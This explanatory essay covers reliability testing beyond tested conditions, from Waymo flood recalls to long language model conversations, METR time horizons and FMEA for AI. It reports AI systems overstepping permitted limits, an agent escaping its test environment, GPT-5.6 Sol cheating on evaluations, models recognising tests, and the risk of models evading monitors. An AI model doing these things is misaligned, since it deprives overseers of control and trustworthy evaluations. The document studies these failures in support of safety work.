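The general danger was also known, since the software could already identify water as potentially impassable. Engadget's *Waymo recalls nearly 4,000 robotaxis* calls the event the second flood incident involving Waymo's San Antonio cars within a month. If so, the company had a more specific warning. But Waymo's filing mentions only one incident, and AccuWeather counted the Atlanta flood as the second.

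Atlanta is a clearer case of extrapolation. Waymo relied on alerts and internal triggers to keep its cars away from floods, and the company said the storm developed too fast for these safeguards. They might have worked in a storm that forecasters had predicted.

### The comparison with human drivers

Waymo's cars have a good overall safety record by the company's own figures. The newest comparison with human drivers covers 170 million driverless miles. According to Waymo data cited in the Los Angeles Times' *Waymo recalls thousands of its driverless cars* (2026), the cars are 13 times safer than human drivers in crashes involving pedestrians, which means about 92% fewer such crashes per mile.

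For these comparisons, Waymo divides its cars' crashes by the miles they have driven. It compares this rate with one for human drivers in the same areas, which it estimates from police-reported crashes and public mileage data. Its researchers used this method in a study published in 2025, covering 56.7 million miles in Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles and Austin. ConsumerAffairs' *Waymo recalls its fleet of robotaxis* describes the study as company-backed. The study compared driving on surface streets, so it provided no evidence about freeways.

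According to the Los Angeles Times' analysis of federal data in *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (2026), Waymo's crash rate per million miles is falling, although its accidents in Los Angeles tripled in 2025 as it put more cars on the road. The falling rate doesn't show how the cars compare with human drivers.

The recalls are consistent with the good average. Most miles are on ordinary streets in ordinary weather, so a car can do very well overall and still fail on most of the flooded roads it encounters. An empty car that ends up in a creek also doesn't add to the injury count.

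The rarer an outcome is, the more miles are needed for a firm conclusion about it. Deaths are so rare that Kalra and Paddock calculated a need for 275 million miles without one. Even if nobody had died in a crash during Waymo's 170 million miles, the zero-failure formula would rule out only rates above 1.76 deaths per 100 million miles at 95% confidence, which is 62% higher than the human rate of 1.09. A fleet as dangerous as human drivers would have about a 16% chance of covering that distance without a death.

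Injuries are much more common than deaths. Kalra and Paddock used a human rate of 77 reported injuries per 100 million miles, which would produce about 131 injuries in 170 million miles. A large reduction from that number would be clear. Waymo's mileage can therefore support a claim about injuries, provided that its crash records are comparable to those for human drivers, but the death rate remains uncertain.

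### Why miles in one climate count for less in another

All these calculations treat every mile as equally informative. For flooding, the relevant trials are encounters with flooded roads, and their number depends heavily on the climate. Suppose that a car drives into one in ten of the flooded roads it meets. In a dry city it meets one every 10 million miles, and in a wet city one every 100,000:

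| | Dry city | Wet city |
|---|---|---|
| Miles driven | 50 million | 50 million |
| Flooded roads met | 5 | 500 |
| Expected number of times a car drives in | 0.5 | 50 |

The company has a 59% chance (0.9⁵) of seeing no such failure in the dry city. If it sees none, it could claim with 95% confidence that its cars drive into floodwater no more than once every 17 million miles. That claim would be correct in the dry city, but in the wet city the same cars with the same software would drive into floodwater once every million miles.

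Counting encounters with flooded roads instead of miles shows how weak the evidence is. Five encounters without a failure rule out only failure rates above 45% per encounter. Ruling out a rate of 10% or more would take 29 encounters without a failure, or about 290 million miles of driving in the dry city and 2.9 million in the wet one. The company could also run 29 trials in a few days on a flooded test track, although the track might not reproduce the currents, darkness and muddy water of a real storm.

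This matters for Waymo because much of its experience comes from dry places. Phoenix, where the service has run longest, is in a desert. In a passage about the state's permit holders, the California State Assembly says Waymo has driven 61.5 million miles since 2023. If those miles were all in California and are part of the 170 million, they make up more than a third of the record.

Miles driven in dry cities are still strong evidence about ordinary traffic elsewhere. Pedestrians step off kerbs and drivers run red lights in Atlanta as they do in Phoenix, so a car that has handled thousands of such events in one city will probably handle most of them in the other. Rain weakens this evidence somewhat, because it lengthens braking distances and can interfere with sensors. A company entering a wetter city can reuse most of its evidence about ordinary traffic, but it needs new tests for wet roads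 and almost entirely new evidence about floods.

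## Language models in longer conversations and tasks than those tested

Waymo's taxis encountered untested conditions when storms flooded the streets. A language model, a program trained on large amounts of text to produce more text, can encounter them just because someone keeps using it. Its developer may test it mainly on single questions and short tasks, while users talk to it for an evening or leave it to work on a problem for days.

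### Safeguards in long conversations

OpenAI trains ChatGPT not to give instructions for self-harm and to direct people who express suicidal intent to a helpline. In *Helping people when they need it most* (August 2025), OpenAI acknowledged that its safeguards work more reliably in common, short exchanges, and that parts of the safety training may degrade as a conversation grows. For example, ChatGPT might correctly point to a helpline when someone first mentions suicide, but many messages later give an answer that the safeguards should have prevented. OpenAI did not give a failure rate or say after how many messages the problem begins.

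Two months later, OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) reported a test aimed at this weakness. The company built long conversations from real situations, choosing ones in which the model was likely to fail, and estimated that its latest models stayed over 95% reliable. Because the cases were deliberately hard, the failure rate in ordinary use should be lower. But even a low rate matters because, by OpenAI's estimate, 0.15% of its weekly users have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. The standard for a good answer is also uncertain, since clinicians who rated ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations agreed only 71% to 77% of the time.

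OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (May 2026) reports the newest results. The tests used conversations in which the danger emerged gradually, with a later request that looked harmless unless it was read with an earlier message. After an update, safe responses in long conversations "improved by 50%" in suicide and self-harm cases and by 16% in cases of harm to others.

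OpenAI gave no absolute rates. If the first figure means half as many safe responses again, the version before the update responded safely in at most two-thirds of the suicide and self-harm cases, because the new rate can't exceed 100%. If it means 50 percentage points, the earlier rate was at most 50%. On either reading, the 95% from October did not carry over to long conversations of this kind. (If OpenAI meant that unsafe responses fell by half, the earlier rate could have been anything.)

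A person can also reveal a plan in one chat and ask a related question in another. For these cases, OpenAI introduced short notes that carry safety-related facts from one conversation to the next for a limited time. In OpenAI's own tests of the update, safe responses across several conversations improved by 39% in suicide and self-harm cases and by 52% in cases of harm to others.

### The same task in one message or several

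Tasks that have a right answer make the effect of a conversation easier to measure. In *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025) gave models the same tasks both in a single message and spread over several.

One task is a children's arithmetic problem. Jay wants 60 snowballs. He makes 20 an hour, but two melt every 15 minutes, so he gains 12 an hour and needs five hours. In the split version, the user first asks how long Jay will take to get ready, then supplies the facts one at a time, with the melting last. A model that answers before the user mentions the melting will probably say three hours, and it then has to abandon that answer.

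The researchers split 600 instructions of six types in this way. Another language model played the user and revealed at most one new piece of information per message. They tested 15 models, running each instruction ten times, for a total of more than 200,000 conversations. As a control, they also put all the pieces into one message as a bulleted list. The average scores for GPT-4.1, one of the strongest models in the study, were:

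| Task | Original instruction | Bulleted list | Several messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Python code | 96.6 | 88.7 | 72.6 |
| Database queries | 93.0 | 86.5 | 46.0 |
| Commands to other software | 94.7 | 98.5 | 62.9 |
| Captions for tables | 54.6 | 54.4 | 28.6 |
| Arithmetic problems | 91.7 | 89.7 | 70.7 |
| Summaries of documents | 26.5 | 26.8 | 13.3 |

Every model did worse on every task when the information came in several messages. The average drop was 39% of the original score. With the bulleted list, models kept 95.1% of their original score on average, so the rewording explains little of the loss.

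Most of the decline was in consistency. For each instruction, the researchers compared a model's good runs (the 90th percentile of its scores) with its bad runs (the 10th percentile). GPT-4.1's good runs fell from an average of 82 to 71, while its bad runs fell from 68 to 24. It could often still do the task, but much less reliably. A developer who saw a conversation succeed once would have learned little about whether it would succeed again.

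This happened even in short conversations. In a smaller experiment with 31 complex instructions, two models became much less consistent as soon as the researchers split the task into two messages. In the version presented at the ICLR conference, Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2026) add that every task fitted within 20,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), well within what most of these models can process. The change that mattered was therefore from one message to two. A developer could test conversations of fifty messages and still miss the problem if each question could be answered on its own.

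The researchers found that models often answered too early, filled gaps with assumptions, and then relied on their earlier answers. Repeating all the previous information with each new message raised GPT-4o's average on four of the tasks from 59.1 to 65.3, still well below the 93.0 it scored with the original instructions. Reducing the randomness in the models' output did little to help. The researchers recommend that users collect all the requirements into one message and start a new conversation.

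The simulated users revealed exactly one fact per message, which real people seldom do, and this may have made the test too hard. But they never changed their minds or left out a necessary fact, and the scoring gave a model credit for its best answer at any point in the conversation, which may have made the test too easy. Laban and colleagues think they probably underestimated the problem. They call the experiment a stress test and do not claim to have measured how models perform in natural conversations.

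### Newer models

Laban's team later repeated the test on models from GPT-5 onward. The Decoder's *Even frontier LLMs from GPT-5 onward lose up to 33% accuracy* reports that the average drop had shrunk from 39% to 33%, and that some models lost only 10% to 20% on Python code. The improvement may be smaller than it looks, because The Decoder describes the 33% as a drop from the bulleted-list result, while the 39% is a drop from the result with the original instructions. Measured from the bulleted list, the earlier drop would have been about 36%.

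Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *What if LLMs Ate Their Words*, ran the experiment independently on five models, including GPT-5.6 Luna and Grok 4.5. The loss varied by model and task, and models that did better with complete instructions did not necessarily handle split ones better.

They also tested whether a model's own earlier answers caused the lower scores. They replaced those answers with the word "Acknowledged", kept the user's messages, and had the model write its final answer again. Scores rose by an average of 2.7 points out of 100, a small gain compared with the losses in the original study. Repeating the word to match the length of each earlier answer barely changed the result, so the gain came from removing what the model had written rather than from shortening the conversation.

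In studies of other kinds of conversation, models scored lower on later questions, but the drops may have causes other than the length of the conversation. In *ThReadMed-QA* (2026), which used real patients' questions, GPT-5's score fell from 75.2 on the first question to 59.0 on the second, and GPT-4o's fell from 58.2 to 50.2. But a patient's second question may be harder than the first. *ToolTurns* (2026) tested models on requests that required them to use software tools. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 74.7% on opening requests and 68.6% on second follow-ups. But the grader had no access to the evidence a model had gathered for earlier requests, so it may have marked some correct answers as unsupported.

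The clearest evidence of stability comes from *MIRAGE* (2026), which tested whether assistants could still use earlier evidence as a conversation's state changed. GPT-5 succeeded in all three states on 76 of 100 questions. Its retention score was 94.0%, compared with 73.9% for Claude 4.5 Haiku.

Average scores can also hide inconsistency. In *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?* (2026), models answered questions using retrieved documents. Splitting the questions lowered Gemma-4-31B's score by an average of only 0.7 points but nearly doubled its inconsistency from run to run. The study concludes that scores on complete questions do not predict how models handle split questions, so developers have to test this directly.

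Training can correct much of the weakness. In *Found in Conversation* (2026), models lost at least 31% on tasks split across a conversation, but recovered 75% to 100% of that loss after training on such conversations. All but the smallest also kept their performance on complete instructions. Developers can therefore extend the range of conversations that a model handles well, provided they know to test for the problem.

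### How METR estimates a time horizon

With tasks, length usually means how long a person would need. METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, uses this measure in METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. It pays skilled professionals to attempt tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and averages the times of those who succeed. It then has an AI system attempt each task six times and fits a curve to the results. One way to write such a curve is

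p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

where p is the probability that the system completes a task, t is the time a person needs, b sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer, and h is the 50% time horizon. When t equals h, p is one half. For an invented system with a horizon of 8 hours and b equal to 1, p is 80% for 2-hour tasks and 20% for 32-hour tasks.

An 8-hour horizon refers to how long tasks take people, not how long the system works. AI systems are usually several times faster than people on tasks they complete. The system's chance of success can also be above or below 50% on a particular 8-hour task. METR gives the example of GPT-5, which had a horizon of 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on about a third, and had mixed results on the rest.

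A 50% chance of success is also a low standard in reliability engineering. The hypothetical system would succeed 99% of the time only on tasks of about 5 minutes. METR doesn't publish 99% horizons because it would need many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few faulty tasks could distort the result.

METR's tasks are self-contained and clearly specified, and a program can score the results. Most jobs involve other people, background knowledge and goals that are harder to check. METR found that AI systems did worse on messier tasks. They also did much worse when METR judged their work as a whole instead of scoring it automatically. A system could therefore fail at a 2-hour office task even though its horizon on METR's tasks is much longer.

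### Where the tasks run out

In January 2026, METR (2026) enlarged its collection from 170 tasks to 228 and raised the number that take people at least 8 hours from 14 to 31. Only five take 16 hours or more, according to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, which cites The Decoder. When METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to its chart in May, it warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with the current tasks. It estimated "at least 16 hours" for that model, with a 95% confidence interval of 8.5 to 55 hours.

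A simplified calculation shows how quickly uncertainty grows when results are extrapolated to longer tasks. Suppose a system succeeds in 80% of its attempts at 8-hour tasks and 70% at 16-hour tasks. Its odds of success fall from 4 to 1 to about 2.3 to 1. If they keep falling by the same factor each time the length doubles, the system would succeed half the time on tasks of about 48 hours. If it had succeeded in 75% of its attempts at 16-hour tasks, the same method would give about 226 hours. With five 16-hour tasks and six attempts at each, the difference between 70% and 75% is one or two attempts.

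METR fits its curve to all the tasks, which makes the estimate steadier than this. But once a system completes most of the longest tasks, the estimate depends on extending the curve past nearly all the data, as Boeing's estimate did when its analysts applied Crater to a huge piece of foam. In March, METR (2026) reported that its results were becoming more sensitive to choices in the analysis. Correcting one modelling mistake had reduced the estimated horizons of recent models by up to 20% and had a smaller effect on earlier ones.

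More attempts at the same tasks would not solve this, because a system that always fails a task will fail it again. METR needs new tasks, and it says in its February progress report that they must be much longer (METR, 2026). Building them is slow and expensive, because timing a 40-hour task means paying a professional for a full working week, or several professionals to get an average. In August 2026, METR still listed the January collection as current.

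### Three values for GPT-5.6 Sol

A test can also become unreliable because a system finds ways to score well without doing the task. In June, METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and detected more cheating than it had with any other public model it had evaluated using the same software set-up. By cheating, METR means exploiting bugs in the test or using strategies that the task forbids. The estimated horizon depends mainly on how METR counts these attempts:

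| Treatment of cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure (METR's usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | Over 270 hours | Not reported |

Counting cheating as failure may underestimate what the model could do if it followed the rules. Counting it as success credits the model with work it did not do. Leaving it out removes all the data for several of the long tasks that matter most to the estimate. The upper limit of 11,400 hours is more than five years of full-time work.

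METR does not consider any of the three values robust. Its usual method places GPT-5.6 Sol roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and behind Claude Mythos, as Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* points out. METR nevertheless concluded from the long-term trend, and from other test scores that OpenAI had shared, that the model's abilities in software and research were not far beyond those of other leading models. OpenAI had the right to review the report before publication, but METR says the review did not change its conclusions.

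### OpenAI's long-running model

METR mainly measured what GPT-5.6 Sol could do. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models*, published on 20 July 2026, is about a different problem, whether a model will stay within its limits. It describes what happened when staff began to use a model that OpenAI had trained to work on its own for very long periods.

OpenAI had already run its existing safety evaluations on the model. It doesn't list what they covered, but it warns that evaluations designed for models that work for shorter periods may miss a long-running model's unwanted actions, and it says that many safety controls check one action at a time. Earlier models usually stopped and returned to the user when they reached a restriction, but this one often kept trying. During limited internal use, it sometimes acted outside its permitted limits, in one case after about an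 hour of trying. A half-hour test would have missed that case, much as GE's one-year test missed its compressor's later failures.

Even a tiny risk per action adds up over a long task. If each action independently has a 0.1% chance of crossing a limit, the chance that at least one of n actions crosses it is 1 − 0.999ⁿ. That is 2% for 20 actions and 63% for 1,000. The true risk may rise faster, because a persistent model can use what it learned from one failed attempt in the next. Steps that look acceptable separately can also combine into a result nobody would have approved.

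OpenAI paused internal use of the model and turned the incidents into new evaluations. It found that its models were worse at remembering instructions during long tasks, and trained this model to do better. It also added a monitor that examines the whole sequence of actions and can pause the work and alert the user. Users can now inspect long sessions more easily.

OpenAI then recreated a few of the situations in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and OpenAI judged all the ones they missed to be low in severity. It restored limited access and said on 20 July that it had seen no serious circumvention of the safeguards in the several weeks since.

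As with Waymo's software fix for construction zones, success on known incidents doesn't show how the safeguards will handle new ones. OpenAI gives neither the number of incidents nor the total hours of use, so outsiders can't tell how much reassurance to take from several weeks without a reported incident. The company partly accepts this criticism, saying that no fixed set of evaluations can anticipate every behaviour and that it also needs monitoring and the ability to stop a model. OpenAI did keep the exposure small by starting with limited use, which GE did not do with its compressor.

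### Success on untested tasks

Some people would object that a tested envelope doesn't suit language models. An inertial unit does one job under conditions that engineers can write down. Developers train a language model on a very wide variety of text, publish no list of conditions under which it works, and often find that it does well on tasks nobody tested it on. On this view, using a model for something new is normal and no particular reason to expect failure.

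Good evidence supports the first part of this argument. OpenAI says its long-running model disproved the Erdős unit distance conjecture, a mathematical claim that nobody had settled before, so no test could have included the answer. In *Found in Conversation*, models trained on one kind of split task needed little further training to improve on other kinds. METR has found similar trends in domains outside its main collection of tasks, though the horizons differ greatly.

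A model has a tested envelope even if its developer doesn't declare one. OpenAI had measured its safeguards in some conversations and not in others, and the difference mattered. The number of messages and the hours of work are easy to record, unlike most differences between texts, so a developer could report the longest conversations and tasks in its tests, and users could compare them with their own.

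How much this matters depends on how much harm a failure does. A mathematician can discard a hundred bad proofs to keep one that works, but nobody can take back a harmful answer after a person in crisis has read it, so a safeguard has to work nearly every time. OpenAI had to pause the same model that disproved the conjecture. Its persistence helped with hard problems but also gave it more opportunities to do things its users did not want.

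### When a model can recognize a test

A compressor runs the same way in a laboratory as in a kitchen if the temperature, load and running time are the same. A language model may behave differently in a test than in real use, even when the tasks are equally long and difficult, because its input can contain signs that it is being tested. For example, the task may be unusually tidy, or the files may have names that no real company would use. If the model's behaviour depends on those signs, the test result can be misleading.

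Suppose a model never oversteps its limits when it recognizes a test, but does so in 10% of long tasks otherwise. If it recognizes nine out of ten tests, it will overstep in only 1% of tests but in 10% of its users' long tasks.

METR saw signs of this ability in GPT-5.6 Sol and reports substantial "situational awareness", meaning that the model produced reasoning about its own circumstances, including the test environment. This does not show that the model behaved better because of the test, and in fact it cheated often and fairly openly.

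METR found that openness somewhat reassuring. It argues that if OpenAI's monitoring catches cheating and attempts to conceal it, the same monitoring would probably catch more dangerous tendencies too. This is also an extrapolation from easily seen behaviour to behaviour that a model might hide. METR recognizes this and says it could become more concerned if future models showed far fewer problems, because they might have learned to avoid detection.

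Developers can make tests harder for a model to recognize by building them from real use, as OpenAI did with its incidents. They can also monitor models in real use, where there is no test to recognize, although a model might detect the monitoring too. METR credits OpenAI with not training its models to make their written reasoning look acceptable, since such training could teach a model to conceal its intentions. Outside evaluators can't tell from ordinary pre-release tests whether a model has become safer or only better at evading the monitors. METR says that finding out would require deep access to the developer's internal systems.

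## Failure mode and effects analysis for AI systems

A developer can test how a model behaves in long conversations only after someone thinks length might matter. Engineers use failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) to think of such conditions in advance, but they developed it for machines whose parts they could list. Researchers have recently adapted it to AI as ML FMEA, which covers mistakes in how developers build a model, and AI-FMEA, which covers failures in the finished system.

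### Why the method needs changing

An engineer analysing a smoke alarm can list the battery, sensor and horn and estimate how often each one fails. A learned model is a large set of numbers, and its developers usually can't say which numbers do a particular job. Zeller's *Safety Assurance of Autonomous Systems using Machine Learning*, an industrial case study from Siemens, describes such systems as "hard to decompose into human-understandable functional blocks".

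A team can write FMEA rows for the tasks a model has to do. Suppose a firm trains a model to read typed invoices, and one of its tasks is to find the total. The team can write a row for a wrong total without knowing how the model reads numbers. But the occurrence rating in that row holds only for the kind of invoices used to estimate it. The model might misread one total in 1,000 on typed invoices, but one in ten on handwritten invoices that small suppliers later begin to send.

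*Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* (2025) shows the assumptions engineers have to make when they put a learned model into a fault tree. The model checks a series of images for a sign, and the system confirms the sign once the model has detected it in enough of them. The analysis assumes the same probability of a miss for every image, defined for random images from a stated range of inputs. Suppose that probability is 10% and the model must detect the sign in three of five images. If the misses are independent, the system misses the sign less than 1% of the time. In fog, however, all five images may be equally unclear, and the model may miss the sign in every one. The paper's worst case is a model that fails consistently in this way.

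### ML FMEA: the pipeline as a production line

Manufacturers have long used process FMEA, a version of the method whose rows describe production steps instead of parts of the product. Schmitt, Seifert and colleagues, most of whom work at the automated-vehicle developer Torc Robotics, applied it to machine learning in *Introducing the ML FMEA* (2025). They noted that existing safety standards call for this kind of analysis but give little guidance on how to do it.

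They divided the development of a model into eleven steps, and for each they listed possible failures and known precautions. The table gives one example per step:

| Step | Possible failure | Precaution |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Collect data requests | Team asks for too little data | Define the problem clearly |
| 2. Collect data | Sample leaves out rare situations | Sample a wide variety of scenarios |
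| 3. Ingest data | Some data get lost in transmission | Resend them, or cross-check other sensors |
| 4. Validate data | Corrupt records go unnoticed | Check the structure of records automatically |
| 5. Preprocess data | Poor handling of missing values introduces bias | Standardize data cleaning |
| 6. Train model | Model fits its training examples too closely | Compare results across subsets of the data |
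| 7. Tune model | Irrelevant inputs reduce accuracy | Remove them |
| 8. Analyse model | Team relies on a single measure | Use several measures |
| 9. Deploy model | Team can't undo a faulty release | Keep a way back to an earlier version |
| 10. Validate model | Test data don't represent actual use | Test with real-world data |
| 11. Analyse model feedback | Performance declines unnoticed | Monitor for changes in the data |

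Validation comes after deployment in this list, although step 9 also includes setting performance thresholds that a model must meet before release.

Schmitt and colleagues also provide a template with the rows partly filled in. The team adds its own ratings and actions. Guide words such as "missing" and "too little" help the team think of causes. The sample rows for step 5 all concern the failure mode "insufficient data preprocessing":

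| Guide word | Cause | Current practice |
|---|---|---|
| Missing | Poor handling of missing values | Standardize data cleaning |
| Incorrect | Wrong scaling distorts relationships in the data | Automate the creation of model inputs |
| Too little | Poorly designed model inputs | Document every transformation |

The last row shows why a team shouldn't copy the template without thinking. Documenting badly designed inputs makes them easier to trace but does not improve them.

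For the invoice model, the important rows are those for steps 1 and 10. If the team requested last year's invoices from large suppliers, all of them typed, and then took its test set from the same files, the model would pass its tests without ever processing a handwritten invoice. Schmitt and colleagues recommend consulting people who know the work. A clerk in the accounts department could probably have told the team that plumbers and gardeners write their invoices by hand.

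*The ML FMEA in Action* (Schmitt, Shinde and colleagues, 2026) added two steps, for a total of thirteen. In "Step Zero", the team defines the problem and analyses the hazards of the whole system before anyone requests data. In the new step 5, the team constructs the ground truth (the answers the model should learn to give) or, for a model that learns by trial and error, the reward signal. Mistakes at this stage are hard to find later. If clerks sometimes mistakenly recorded an invoice's total before tax, the model may learn to do the same, and a test based on the clerks' records would count those answers as correct.

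The 2026 paper also sets out severity, occurrence and detection criteria for machine learning, because its authors found the usual ones ambiguous. In 2025, the method's developers wrote that they still needed a proof of concept. They now call the method "proven" and illustrate the additions with automated vehicles and humanoid robots. However, the developers carried out these applications themselves, and the abstract gives no count of the failures they found.

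### AI-FMEA: the system in use

A model can work as intended and still contribute to a failure. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (Pan, Hong and Xie, 2026) gives the example of a maintenance assistant that retrieves an outdated procedure. The language model presents it as current, a technician follows it, and the repair goes wrong although no single component appears to have failed.

Their AI-FMEA therefore covers the whole system, including agents, which are AI systems that plan and carry out actions with software tools. It sorts failures into four levels. The examples here suppose that the firm has given an agent the job of paying its invoices:

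| Level | What fails | Example | Some of the controls |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Technical component | The model, its data or other software | Model misreads a handwritten total | Monitoring for changed inputs, checking sources |
| 2. Operational loop | The cycle of checking, acting and stopping | Agent skips the comparison with the purchase order | Automatic validation, rollback, referral to a person |
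| 3. Agentic conduct | The agent's compliance with its limits | Agent changes a supplier's bank details without permission | Minimal permissions, independent approval |
| 4. Network and governance | Cooperation among agents, or supervision | Checking agent sees only the paying agent's summary | Independent verification, automatic cut-offs |

One incident can involve all four levels. Pan and colleagues describe cybersecurity tests in which an agent found a way out of its test environment, continued past the intended boundary, affected real systems, and exposed weak supervision of the test. A team that analyzed only the first level would fix the gap in the network and leave the agent's permissions unchanged.

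Each AI-FMEA row lists a failure mode, its typical causes, the signals that reveal it, and the engineering controls. If the failure mode is a change in the inputs, the causes include new users and new kinds of document. One signal is a rise in errors on "sentinel" cases, a fixed set whose correct answers are known. The controls include retesting the affected cases and sending doubtful ones to a person. The signals column is especially useful for models that can get worse without any visible fault, as the sepsis model did. The summary table has no severity, occurrence or detection ratings, so a team would have to set priorities separately.

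Pan and colleagues recommend giving an agent a written procedure, like one for a junior operator, that lists permitted tools, prohibited actions and conditions for stopping. They don't rely on the agent to follow it, so they would also restrict its authority as if it were an untrusted account and send every payment, message or request for credentials through a separate program that the agent can't change or switch off. Another monitor, like the one OpenAI added for its long-running model, would look at the whole sequence of actions.

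Adding a second agent to check the first may help less than it seems. Pan and colleagues cite experiments in which agents built on the same model tended to fail together, much as Ariane 5's two identical guidance units did. They also cite evidence that, in some hierarchies, agents exceeded their authority more often as tasks passed down through more levels.

The paper's three case studies cover driverless cars leaving autonomous mode, a laboratory test of a classifier, and simulated errors in perception. They demonstrate statistical methods for reliability data but do not test whether AI-FMEA helps a team find failures.

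### Three rows for the invoice model

Suppose the firm's software pays an invoice automatically unless the model reports low confidence or leaves a field blank, in which case a clerk looks at it. Handwritten invoices then begin to arrive. The team writes three rows:

| Failure mode | Cause | Effect | Existing control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong amount with high confidence | A handwritten 1 looks like a typed 7 | Firm pays $7,400 instead of $1,400 | None, because clerks see only low-confidence readings |
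| Field left blank | Model can't find the total | Clerk types it in and payment is a day late | Software rejects blank fields |
| Supplier misidentified | Model picks the closest name on its list | Firm pays the wrong company | Clerks see only low-confidence matches |

The firm then adds a check for unfamiliar input. This is a program that compares each page with the training invoices and sends it to a clerk if it looks too different. The invented scores below multiply severity, occurrence and detection, in that order:

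| Failure mode | Typed invoices | Handwritten invoices | Handwritten, with the check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong amount with high confidence | 8 × 2 × 9 = 144 | 8 × 7 × 9 = 504 | 8 × 7 × 3 = 168 |
| Field left blank | 3 × 2 × 1 = 6 | 3 × 8 × 1 = 24 | 3 × 8 × 1 = 24 |
| Supplier misidentified | 7 × 2 × 8 = 112 | 7 × 5 × 8 = 280 | 7 × 5 × 4 = 140 |

Handwriting raises only the occurrence ratings, which are guesses until the firm has tried the model on a sample of handwritten invoices. A clerk's check doesn't help the model read handwriting, so occurrence stays high, but the clerk can correct the error before the firm pays. The detection rating improves less for a misidentified supplier, because the clerk may accept a plausible name that is already filled in.

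The check makes no difference to blank fields, which the software already caught. Pan and colleagues would count some of these blanks as successes, because they consider it reliable behavior for a system to recognize that it can't support an answer and refer the case to a person. The firm might even prefer a model that leaves more fields blank if it also makes fewer confident mistakes.

### What the check misses

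Some suppliers type an invoice and then cross out the total and write a new one by hand. Almost the whole page looks familiar, so the check lets it through, but the model still has to read handwriting. Suppose the firm receives 10,000 invoices a month and its clerks correct every error on the pages they see:

| Kind of invoice | Number | Wrong amounts without the check | Share the check sends to clerks | Wrong amounts with the check |
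|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typed | 9,000 | 9 | 2% | 8.8 |
| Handwritten | 900 | 90 | 90% | 9 |
| Typed, with the total corrected by hand | 100 | 10 | 5% | 9.5 |
| All | 10,000 | 109 | 10% | 27.3 |

The check prevents three-quarters of the wrong payments but requires clerks to look at about 1,000 pages. It hardly affects the corrected invoices, which are 1% of the total and now cause about a third of the remaining errors. These invoices need their own row, with detection still at 9 and a score of 504. The check also misses errors on pages that really are familiar, such as a typed invoice on which the model picks the total before tax.

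Comparing the amount with the purchase order would catch many of these errors, because the comparison doesn't depend on how the page looks. It wouldn't work for invoices without a purchase order, so the firm might use both controls.

Yang and Wang (2025), in *Taming Silent Failures*, found a similar gap in a test of software that monitors a pedestrian detector. The monitor's rule required the detector to identify any pedestrian within 30 metres with high confidence in at least 90% of video frames. In 100 difficult simulated scenes, with rain, fog, glare or partly hidden pedestrians, the detector broke the rule 31 times, and the monitor caught 29 of these failures. In the other two, the detector confidently classified the pedestrian as something else, such as a statue, an error that no written rule covered.

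Yang and Wang propose adding a rule that the detector must never label a real pedestrian as a statue. In a simulation, the monitor can look up what the object really is. On the road, it would need another source of information, such as a second sensor, to detect a violation.

### Do these analyses find failures that tests miss?

*From plane crashes to algorithmic harm* (Rismani, Shelby and colleagues, 2022) was an early study of whether people who work on machine learning would find the methods useful. The researchers interviewed 30 people at six companies who assess the social and ethical risks of machine learning systems. They spent about five minutes introducing FMEA, using a car tyre as the example, and about ten minutes discussing it. They did the same for STPA, which looks for unsafe interactions, using a surgical technique as the example.

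The participants liked the structure of both methods. They could readily name failure modes, such as a chatbot responding worse to people from poorer areas, but doubted that they could name them all. Several also found it hard to rate probabilities. One researcher said that you don't know whether some future harms are 10% or 90% likely. Participants also expected company incentives to interfere, because product teams earn credit for launches. These were first impressions from people with no background in safety engineering, and the study did not measure whether either method uncovers more failures.

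In a follow-up, *From Silos to Systems*, Rismani, Dobbe and Moon (2024) applied STPA to a sepsis warning model for premature babies, an automatic insulin system, and text-to-image programs. They concluded that STPA's main steps work for AI with some changes, and wrote a guideline called PHASE. Their cases show that researchers can carry out such an analysis, but not that it finds failures tests would have missed.

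Hong, Timperley and Kästner (2025), in *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design*, write that developers of machine-learning products rarely adopt FMEA or STPA because these methods take a lot of work and require experienced safety engineers. They propose having language models do part of an STPA while people check the critical steps.

The most encouraging result comes from Google, though it concerns the reliability of services rather than learned models. According to *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (2025), two engineers working part-time for five months used STPA to find defects. Doing the analysis at the start "would likely have prevented at least 4 major incidents". The engineers made this judgement in hindsight, possibly knowing about the incidents.

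In *Monitoring Agentic Systems Before They're Reliable*, Boston, Hanson and colleagues (2026) used FMEA to decide which warnings from a running system deserve a person's attention. They tested an early-stage agent system on artificial audit documents for 120 companies. For 100 companies, they ran it once on clean documents and once on a version with a planted error. The other 20 had only clean documents, which brought the total to 220 runs. The system had two known defects. It treated every document as an invoice, and the step meant to compare documents with one another received none to compare.

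The monitors produced 10,453 findings but did not reveal the planted errors, because runs with and without an error looked the same. The triage rules sent 243 findings to people. Of these, 220 came from a simulator fault that counted hidden computer files as missing documents, leaving 23 others. Boston and colleagues argue that the method saves time by focusing attention on about 2% of the findings.

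The rules also sent the wrong findings to automatic tracking. Treating every document as an invoice caused 10,057 findings, all rated "marginal", so the rules did not require anyone to review them, even though this defect helped to hide the planted errors. An engineer who looked at the totals would have noticed the same finding about 46 times in every run, but the rules were based only on each finding's severity. Boston and colleagues had also planned to consider probability and exposure, but their test could not provide the data.

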